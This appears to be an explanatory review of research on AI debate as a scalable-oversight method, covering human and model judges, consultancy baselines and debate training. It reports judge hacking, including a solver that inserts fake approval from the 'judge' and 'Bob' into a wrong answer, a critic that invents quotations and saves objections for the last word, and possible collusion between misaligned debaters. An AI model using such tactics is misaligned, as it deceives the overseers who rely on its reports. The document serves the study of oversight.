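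The researcher who questioned the score also objected that the format seemed more like a grader with extra help than an adversarial debate, because the critic could agree. In the researcher's view, adversarial debate is what research on scalable oversight most needs to test. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their format was collaborative and said they hoped to study both collaborative and adversarial debate. They had earlier tried having two models propose competing solutions, but stopped because debaters judged only on their final answers had no incentive to engage with each other.

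### People who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on COVID-19, which people tend to feel more strongly about than programs or puzzles. They recruited 68 judges in the United States, half of whom accepted mainstream views about COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical. The judges assessed factual claims, such as that homemade masks block less than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers using scientific sources, and the judge could question them.

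Judges were right 63.2% of the time before the debates and 70.1% afterwards. In consultancies, where the adviser argued for a wrong answer about half the time, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The difference between debate and consultancy was largest among judges with mainstream views, who finished at 71.1% after debate and 55.9% after consultancy. Sceptics finished at 69.0% after debate and 64.3% after consultancy, a gap that could be due to chance.

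Debate helped partly because it led judges away from correct answers less often than consultancy did. Judges with mainstream views switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates. Their broadly correct view of the subject didn't protect them from an adviser who argued for a specific falsehood.

Debate also made judges' confidence a better guide to their accuracy, though not a very good one. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. A judge who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is slightly worse than the judges did after debate but better than they did after consultancy.

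*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* controls more carefully for what people believed beforehand. The researchers chose ten little-known scientific and technological subjects and wrote ten pairs of specific statements about each, with one true and one false statement in every pair. They first asked participants about the general subject, and balanced the groups so that about half started with the right general belief. Each person judged only one debate, so nothing they learned in one debate could affect how they judged another.

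One of the subjects is supersonic aircraft. Someone who thinks they never existed will probably also think that American policy in the 1970s dealt with exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. Participants chose between two such statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater made three speeches of up to 100 words.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate. In the consultancy group, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance.

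These judges started below 50%, so if the debate had only made them doubt their first answer and guess at random, their accuracy would still have risen to 50%. That accounts for just over half of the improvement. The percentages imply a group of 92 people, and in a group that small, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Debate did correct mistaken beliefs, but this experiment is weak evidence that it leads people to the truth from a neutral starting point. Rahman and colleagues' result is more reassuring because their judges started at 63%, so guessing at random would have lowered their accuracy.

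A supervisor could get more accurate verdicts from the same judges by relying only on the confident ones. Across the pooled verdicts of people who had read debates alone and those who later discussed them in groups, 61.3% were right. Among verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, 74.0% were right. Raising the threshold to 85% brought accuracy to 75.0% but left only 27.6% of the verdicts, so a supervisor would need to investigate the rest another way.

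Combining several people's verdicts also helped. When each person's vote counted in proportion to their confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% afterwards. Discussing the debate as a group did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

### Model judges that already know the answer

The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tests eight models without giving them any prior belief, and the table shows six of them.

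| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Clear change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The other two, both small open models, also became less accurate, but not clearly so. Claude Sonnet 4's drop could be due to chance, and consultancy lowered its accuracy more, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

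Most of these models had probably learned the facts from their training data, so a debate could teach them little, but a persuasive argument for the false statement could still lead them to abandon a correct answer. Khan and colleagues found their large gains with judges who couldn't have known the answer, because it depended on a text they hadn't read.

To imitate people with mistaken opinions, the researchers instructed some models to adopt a false general belief and answer from that point of view, but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy then rose from 3.5% before debate to 20.2% afterwards, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. A model that kept giving the wrong answer may have been following the instruction to answer from the assigned point of view rather than failing to understand the debate.

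Other model judges have done better. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o imitate each human participant by giving it that person's age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs. These judges were right in 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew whom they were addressing, and in 77.3% when they didn't. Without the descriptions, GPT-4o was right in 69.8%, about the same as the human participants. The title of the 2026 paper is therefore too sweeping as a statement about AI judges in general, though it describes most of the models tested in that paper.

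In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, judges on panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 often gave in to the majority. Judges who alone held the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while those who alone held the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels made up of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but their members also had different demographic descriptions, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped.

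### How far the debaters are ahead of the judge

A judge may not need help from debaters who are only slightly more capable than he is, and he may not be able to use help from debaters who are far more capable.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* includes a case where the gap in ability between judge and debaters was too small for debate to help much. On the code problems, debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points when the judge was Qwen3.5-35B. When the researchers replaced the judge with the same model as the debaters and simplified its instructions, the lead fell to 1.9 points, which could be chance. Debate scores barely changed, from 0.833 to 0.839, but consultancy scores rose from 0.692 to 0.820. The better judge could find most of the errors without the critic's help.

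Kenton and colleagues found that when the judge could see everything the debaters could, it was sometimes less accurate with debate than working alone, both when it was the same model as the debaters and when it was much weaker. The result for weaker judges would fit the fall in Gemma-3-4B's accuracy, since it is a small model judging debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The human judges fit less well, because they knew least about the subjects and still improved.

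Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure the effect of the gap directly. They had many pairs of models play a debate game and gave each model two ratings, one as a judge and one as a debater trying to mislead. The ratings follow the Elo system used in chess. If the judge's rating is *G* and the debater's is *H*, the judge's chance of success is

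1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Equal ratings give a 50% chance, and a judge rated 400 points below the debater would succeed about 9% of the time.

They then plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, measured by its position on a public leaderboard. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly, more capable models were better judges but hardly any better at misleading. The same was roughly true on two other sets of questions, while on a fourth neither rating changed much. This is encouraging because it suggests that a good judge might cope with much stronger debaters. But the models had only been prompted to deceive a judge, not trained to do so.

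The researchers used the fitted lines to estimate how well oversight would work across a larger gap in general ability. A trusted model could supervise a slightly stronger one, which would then supervise an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each succeed 75% of the time will both succeed only 56% of the time.

Engels and colleagues estimate that debate, with the best number of steps, succeeds 51.7% of the time when the gap in general ability is 400 points. This is much higher than in their other oversight games, where guessing at random almost never succeeds, but it is only 1.7 percentage points better than a judge would do in a debate by picking a side at random. The estimate also relies on straight lines fitted to the results of fairly simple games, so it is more useful as a warning about large gaps than as a forecast.

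### Letting the advisers change their minds

If judges struggle to choose between two skilled debaters, the debaters could try to settle the question themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* tests this with pairs of models that gave different answers to the same question. In each turn, both models identify their main point of disagreement, then either keep their answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model gives the final verdict. In the comparison debates, the models must defend their original answers throughout.

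The researchers used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two models was right. Averaged over three sets of questions, two pairs of advisers and two judges, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two advisers arguing separately | 57.0% |
| Collaboration | 62.1% |
| Taking the stronger adviser's answer | 64.6% |

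The judge scored much higher with debate than alone because the debate narrowed the choice to two answers, one of which was always right. Picking between them at random would have scored 50%, and the debate did not help the judge choose any better than that.

Collaboration did better than debate in 10 of the 12 combinations, but the judge contributed almost nothing. The two advisers nearly always agreed, and in the tests where the researchers counted, GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. So the 62.1% measures how often the advisers agreed on the correct answer. On average, a supervisor would have done slightly better by ignoring the discussion and following the stronger adviser, but would have needed to know which adviser was stronger on those questions.

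Agreement is also weak evidence if one adviser gives in easily. When GPT-4o worked with Claude Sonnet 4, 86% of GPT-4o's recorded moves were changes of answer, many from right to wrong. On the hardest questions, accuracy was about 38% when this pair collaborated and about 57% when the judge saw their separate arguments. The other pair, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, changed answers more selectively and averaged 67.6% accuracy, better than either model alone.

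The researchers assume that the advisers are honest. If both tried to get this judge to accept the same falsehood, they could agree on it immediately, and the judge would almost certainly approve. The researchers argue that debate would be similarly vulnerable to dishonest models, but debate at least rewards one side for exposing the other. Collaboration gives up that incentive, which was meant to make debate safe, and relies on the advisers aiming for the right answer. It is still a reasonable way to combine honest models with different knowledge.

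Collaboration helped most when the judge was weak. With the GPT-4o and Claude pair, it beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges, but debate led by about 3 points for stronger judges.

### What debate should have to beat

The studies differ in what the judge could see and in what they compared debate with, which explains much of the disagreement between them.

| Study | Judge | Task | What the judge lacked | Comparison | Result |
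|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | People | Reading questions | Full access to the passage | No debate | No improvement |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Reading questions | The passage | Consultancy | Debate better |
| Khan and colleagues | Models and people | Reading questions | The passage | Unaided judge | 76% against 48% for models, 88% against 60% for people |
| Kenton and colleagues | Models | Reading, maths, code and logic | The passage, in some tasks | Unaided judge | Clear gains mainly with a hidden passage |
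| Rahman and colleagues | People | COVID-19 claims | The debaters' sources | Consultancy, adviser wrong about half the time | 70.1% against 60.0% |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | Models | Code and puzzles | Only ability | Consultancy, adviser chooses its answer | Better in three of five pairs |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | People | Little-known science | Expert knowledge | Their own earlier answers | 57.6% against 41.3% |
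| The same study | Models | Little-known science | Often nothing | Their own earlier answers | One clear gain, one clear fall, six unclear |
| Engels and colleagues | Models | Mainly general knowledge | Ability, across a projected gap | Guessing | 51.7% against 50% |
| *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* | Models | Expert-level questions | Only ability | Collaboration | 49.2% against 62.1% |

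Debate can score higher than consultancy only because it misleads the judge less. On the mathematics problems in Elasky and colleagues' table, consultancy always scored lower than showing the judge the solution alone, because the proposer's explanations persuaded the judge to approve wrong answers. Debate between the gpt-oss models beat consultancy by 0.746 to 0.682, but the judge scored 0.750 when shown only the solution. Debate scored well above that solution-only baseline in only four of the eight rows.

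Debate also uses more computing power than a consultancy, since two models speak instead of one. To check whether this explained debate's advantage, the researchers gave the larger Qwen judge on code a second adviser, which solved the problem independently and defended its own solution. The judge's score rose only from 0.695 to 0.717, far below what it reached with a critic that examined the solution under discussion.

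The most disputed choice is how often the consultancy adviser should be wrong. Many experiments assign it the wrong answer half the time, to match a debate between one right and one wrong answer. Real models are right more often than that on many questions, and they normally choose which answer to defend. Fabien Roger proposed "open consultancy" in 2024 for this reason, and Elasky and colleagues used this version.

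The results of Rahman and colleagues show how much depends on this choice. They report accuracy separately for advisers who argued for right and wrong answers. Combining their figures, judges were right about 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If the adviser is right with probability *r*, the judge's expected accuracy is therefore

0.37 + 0.47*r*.

Consultancy would match debate's 70% accuracy if the adviser were right about 70% of the time (*r* ≈ 0.7). With an adviser who is right 90% of the time, it would score about 79%. The calculation assumes that people would react to each argument as they did in the experiment. If they knew the adviser was usually right, they would probably trust it more, which would make them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

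So a single adviser may serve people better than a debate on everyday questions that a model usually gets right. But oversight has to work when the model is wrong, by mistake or on purpose. On those questions, judges in this experiment were right 37% of the time with the adviser alone and about 70% of the time when an opponent argued for the correct answer.

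## What happens when debaters are trained to win

In most experiments so far, the verdict did not affect how the debaters argued next time. When debaters are trained with the verdict as their reward, they keep whatever tactics win, so they are much more likely to find a weakness in the judge that debaters without this training don't happen to exploit.

Suppose a debater falsely claims in 5% of its closing speeches that the opponent has conceded, and the judge always believes it. If the debater writes 20 closing speeches and keeps the one the judge likes best, that speech will contain the trick 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Reinforcement learning makes the trick even more common because it changes the model. The model then uses the trick more often in its next batch of speeches, and can also start using it on questions that weren't in its training.

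A judge's preference for the last speaker doesn't have to distort training, because many training methods compare a speech with other speeches made from the same position. If every closing speech gets the same bonus, the bonus doesn't affect the comparison. The preference does distort training when a particular kind of speech wins because nobody can answer it, such as a false objection saved for the end. And if the last speaker wins every debate, all closing speeches earn the same reward and the debaters learn nothing.

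### One training step

In 2023, Anthropic reported on training versions of Claude 2 to debate questions from QuALITY, using passages that the judge couldn't see. One training step went as follows:

1. A program picked a question with one correct and one incorrect answer.
2. The same model wrote an argument for each answer, without seeing the other argument.
3. A judge model read both arguments and gave each answer a score.
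4. Each argument earned its own answer's score minus the other's.
5. An update made the model more likely to write arguments like the winner and less likely to write arguments like the loser.

Each argument's score is the logarithm of the odds the judge gives its answer. If the judge gives answer A an 80% chance, the argument for A earns ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, and the argument for B earns about −1.4. The score doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so if B was correct, the model learns to argue more like the side that was wrong.

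Anthropic used the correct answers to train the judge alongside the debaters. After 50 steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions had risen from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. The debaters also became more persuasive, but more skilful debaters didn't clearly make the judge more accurate. When one debater was stronger than the other, accuracy depended heavily on which one had the correct answer.

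Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, did find a link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy. Their debaters were versions of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, and the judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on earlier human verdicts. Each debate had two rounds, and in each round both sides wrote their speeches simultaneously. The researchers had the model write two versions of a speech, continued the debate from each, and trained the model towards the version that left the judge more confident in the side the speech argued for.

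The debater won 31% of debates against other versions of itself before this training and 67% afterwards. Judges were 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters. Consultants trained to persuade the same judge without an opponent also became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as much from the passage as before, while the consultants seemed to quote less and mostly repeated themselves.

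The debaters' replies to each other did little to help judges. Across all versions, judges were right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% after reading two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments. Judges were as accurate when each debater gave one speech as when each gave two. Competition seems to have improved each side's evidence rather than its refutations.

### Training with and without an opponent

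In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) let the model choose its own answer. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model's judgment provides the reward. Reward hacking means earning more reward without doing the task better, and it is also called judge hacking when the reward comes from a judge.

The task was to solve mathematics problems like those in an American high-school competition. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who criticised it. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged whether Alice's final answer was right. The researchers ran the judge eight times on each debate and split the reward in proportion to the votes, so six votes for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. They never trained the judge, and they used the correct answers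 only to measure the results.

In the comparison runs, the judge saw Alice's solution without a critique. Her reward kept rising, but her accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With Bob as an opponent, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training Alice directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%.

The two-point improvement is small, and the researchers acknowledge that their calculation overstates its certainty because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider it more important that accuracy didn't decline. On questions without an answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy peaks, so they don't know when to stop training.

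Part of this stability may come from slower learning. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained Alice, so she had less opportunity per step to learn to deceive the judge. Slower training alone wouldn't easily explain a higher peak, but a comparison run with the same learning rate would show more clearly how much of the stability is due to Bob.

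Without Bob, Alice learned to write comments in the voices of the judge and a supposed opponent. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of her solutions contained such comments. In one problem, a secretary always types the top letter on a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, letter 8 has been typed by lunchtime, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch.

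Alice's answer was 128. She considered every possible set of earlier letters left on the pile, but assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch. It could also have been typed before lunch, or have arrived after some of the others had been typed, and counting these cases brings the total to 704. She then wrote into her solution that "Bob" said he couldn't find any flaws and that the "judge" called the logic clean. The real judge repeated her reasoning and approved it.

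A real critic was more useful than a second solution. When the judge saw two solutions and the researchers rewarded the one it preferred, Alice learned to hack the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time.

### How the critic learned to win

Bob speaks last in this two-speech format. In early runs, the judge favoured long critiques, so Bob's grew longer until he won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that Alice's accuracy collapsed in these runs, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper. They say Bob has a clear advantage because he can adapt his critique to her solution, while her solution has to withstand any critique he might choose.

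The researchers stopped the collapse by limiting Bob's critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and penalising longer ones. All the successful debate results depend on this rule. It may also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle mistake, which is one of the main reasons to have a critic.

Even with the limit, Bob became less honest. His usual instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, because his reward depended only on Alice losing. Instructing him instead to present the strongest case against her led to the same behaviour. He sometimes identified real gaps in her reasoning, but he also complained about trivial ambiguities in the question.

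The researchers then made the judge weaker by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. Bob now invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question, and he easily persuaded the judge. Giving Alice a rebuttal kept the judge's verdicts more accurate as training continued, and she solved nearly as many problems as she had with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. With the stronger judge, early runs showed no benefit from adding a rebuttal.

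Alice's rebuttals weren't much better than Bob's critiques. She used bold text, capital letters and accusations. But Bob gains less from a made-up quotation when Alice can point out that it isn't in her solution, which may be why an extra speech helped despite the rhetoric.

### Saving an objection for the last speech

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to hack the judge. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was Llama 3.1 8B in some runs and another copy of Qwen3-30B in others. In one format, the solver gave a solution and the critic responded. The other added a rebuttal and then a final statement from the critic, so the critic spoke last in both.

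In the longer format, the critic learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct, and then to attack it in the final statement, when the solver had no turn left to respond. After about 50 training steps with the Llama judge, its verdicts were correct much less often, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions. The same problem developed more slowly with the stronger judge.

This is the clearest case so far of a debater learning to exploit the last word. But the critic also used extremely harsh language, which might have worked in an earlier speech too. Running the same debates with simultaneous final statements would show how much speaking last mattered.

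The solver nevertheless became more accurate throughout training. With the weaker judge, its final accuracy in both debate formats fell between that of a solver trained without an opponent and that of one trained on the correct answers, although this comparison comes from a single run of each. With the stronger judge, final accuracy was about the same in both formats.

A judge can be wrong most of the time and still reward correct solutions more often than incorrect ones. Suppose it approves 30% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones. If 80% of the solutions are correct, its verdict is right only 42% of the time, but a correct solution is still three times as likely as an incorrect one to earn the reward.

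In the terms used earlier, the critic is right and speaks last when the solution is wrong, so *a* = 0.9. The solver is right and speaks first when the solution is correct, so *b* = 0.3. If half of the solutions were correct, the last speaker would win 80% of debates. But *a* + *b* − 1, which measures how much the reward favours the truth, is 20 percentage points. The solver would lose its incentive to be right only if the critic's advantage grew enough to close this gap.

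### More rounds and stronger critics

Training runs are expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment selected among a model's outputs instead of training the model. For each question, the researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model judged every combination. They could then simulate a more strongly optimised critic by selecting the most damaging of several critiques, and a more strongly optimised solver by selecting the solution with the best score after the critique.

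The study used 28 questions from LiveCodeBench, which tests programming; ARC-AGI-1, which consists of visual puzzles; and miniF2F, where the solver writes a proof in Lean. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the speeches in the main experiment, and Qwen3.6-35B judged them with a single "yes" or "no".

On the programming questions, selecting solutions the judge liked made the solver win more often but solve fewer problems. Adding a critic reversed this, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. A rebuttal also helped on the puzzles. On both sets, the solver improved more than it did by thinking for longer without an opponent.

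For the Lean proofs, adding a rebuttal reduced accuracy while raising the solver's win rate more than in the other tasks. Whether a proof works in Lean can depend on the exact name of a theorem in a library. A judge who can't run the program has to choose between a critic who says the theorem doesn't exist and a solver who says it does. If the judge tends to believe the solver because the solver replies last, the rebuttal only makes faulty proofs more convincing. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

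Selecting stronger critiques made almost no difference to average accuracy. It seemed to help on five of the ten programming questions, where the stronger critic was better at finding an input that made the program fail. In a follow-up analysis, most of the gain from additional critiques came from averaging the judge's scores over them, not from picking the most damaging one.

One critique that Arcadia Alignment presents as a success contains an error. The program had to calculate the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point on a tree. The critic considered a tree with one point in the middle and one on either side, and said that the program gives six steps when the answer is four. The answer is five, because the walk reaches one end in one step and then takes four more on average to reach the other. The program was wrong, so the verdict was right. But the judge's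 estimate that the program was correct fell to zero because of a false counterexample, and the same critique could have led the judge to reject a correct program.

The results seem to conflict with those from DeepMind, where, in preliminary tests, debates against an untrained critic did no better than training without an opponent. The amount of optimisation may explain the difference. A long training run can teach a solver the weaknesses of a fixed critic across thousands of questions, which selecting from 20 solutions can't do. Arcadia Alignment's estimates were also too noisy to rule out a small benefit from a stronger critic.

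### Whether these experiments measured the last word

None of the experiments directly measured whether training increased the last-speaker advantage. Some had no last speaker, and the others gave the last speech to a debater with a fixed role.

| Experiment | Order of speeches | Could it detect a learned advantage? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One speech each, simultaneous | No, nobody speaks last |
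| Arnesen and colleagues | Two speeches each, simultaneous | No, nobody speaks last |
| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Solver, critic, sometimes solver again | Only by comparing the two formats |
| Concurrent mathematics experiment | Solver, critic, sometimes both again | No, the critic always speaks last |
| Arcadia Alignment | Solver, then optionally critic and solver | Only by comparing the formats |

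Reversing the order isn't possible in these formats, because nobody can criticise a solution before it exists. But a rebuttal transfers the last word from the critic to the solver. Let *w*₂ be the solver's win rate with two speeches and *w*₃ the win rate with three, each averaged equally over correct and incorrect solutions. The last-speaker advantage across the two formats is then

(*w*₃ − *w*₂) / 2.

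If the solver won 45% of the two-speech debates and 61% of the three-speech ones, the advantage of speaking last would be 8 percentage points, half the difference. Repeating the calculation during training would show whether the advantage was growing. This measure would include the value of an extra reply as well as any recency bias, as do the comparisons of sequential debates described earlier.

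DeepMind's main measure of the judge doesn't show which speaker the judge favours. It is the correlation between verdicts and correct answers, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one who does no better than chance. If half of the solutions are correct, a judge who approves 90% of the correct solutions and 60% of the incorrect ones gets the same score as one who approves 40% and 10%. In a two-speech debate, the first judge favours the solver, who speaks first, and the second favours the critic, who speaks last.

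DeepMind also told the judge to ignore who spoke last, but only in the three-speech debates. Comparing the formats would therefore mix the effect of this warning with that of the rebuttal.

The results rule out the worst case, in which the last speaker always wins and training gives Alice no reason to solve problems correctly. With the weaker judge, she did better when she spoke last.

### What the safety case requires

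*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The argument that such an agent is safe depends on four claims: that it has become good at debate, that this makes it mostly honest, that it won't become much less honest once in use, and that the setting it works in can tolerate some errors.

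In the DeepMind runs, Alice stopped clearly improving after about 40% of training and Bob after about 25%, but these plateaus don't show that they had found the best strategies. Bob learned to classify solutions reasonably well when the researchers rewarded him for correct classifications, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the right verdict. He may therefore lose some debates because he can't convince the judge of a mistake he could have recognised.

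Whether honesty helps a debater win depends on the judge and the rules. The judge must not make systematic errors that debaters can learn to exploit, but judges in these experiments made several, including trusting long critiques, invented quotations and emphatic language. The rules must give an honest debater a way to win despite the errors that remain. Word limits and rebuttals helped with particular judges, but a critic who can raise a new objection in the final statement has a reason to withhold it until then. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that other formats or instructions to the judge might reduce this kind of hacking.

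The DeepMind team also argues that Bob doesn't have to be honest. Developers would keep only Alice's first answer when the model is in use, so Bob can act like a lawyer who makes the strongest possible case whatever the facts. However, the same model learned both roles, and the team left for future work how debate training affects deception in general. Accuracy in mathematics is also a limited measure of honesty, since a solver can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

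There is some evidence that training can undo a simple instruction to deceive. When the DeepMind researchers told Alice to give convincing wrong answers, she did so at first but later solved the problems correctly, reaching about the same peak accuracy as without the instruction. In a test with the weaker judge, this happened even when they also told Bob to mislead the judge, although the verdicts became less reliable. The researchers call this a relatively mild test, because an instruction is easier to abandon than a habit learned in training.

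The safety case also requires the agent to stay honest after initial training, so it relies on continuing to train the agent while it is in use. Accuracy stayed stable in DeepMind's experiment, which is encouraging, but the experiment covered one kind of task over a limited run. How many errors are tolerable depends on where the company uses the agent, which none of these experiments tested.

All of this assumes that the two sides compete. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge, so they propose starting debate training before a model has that aim.
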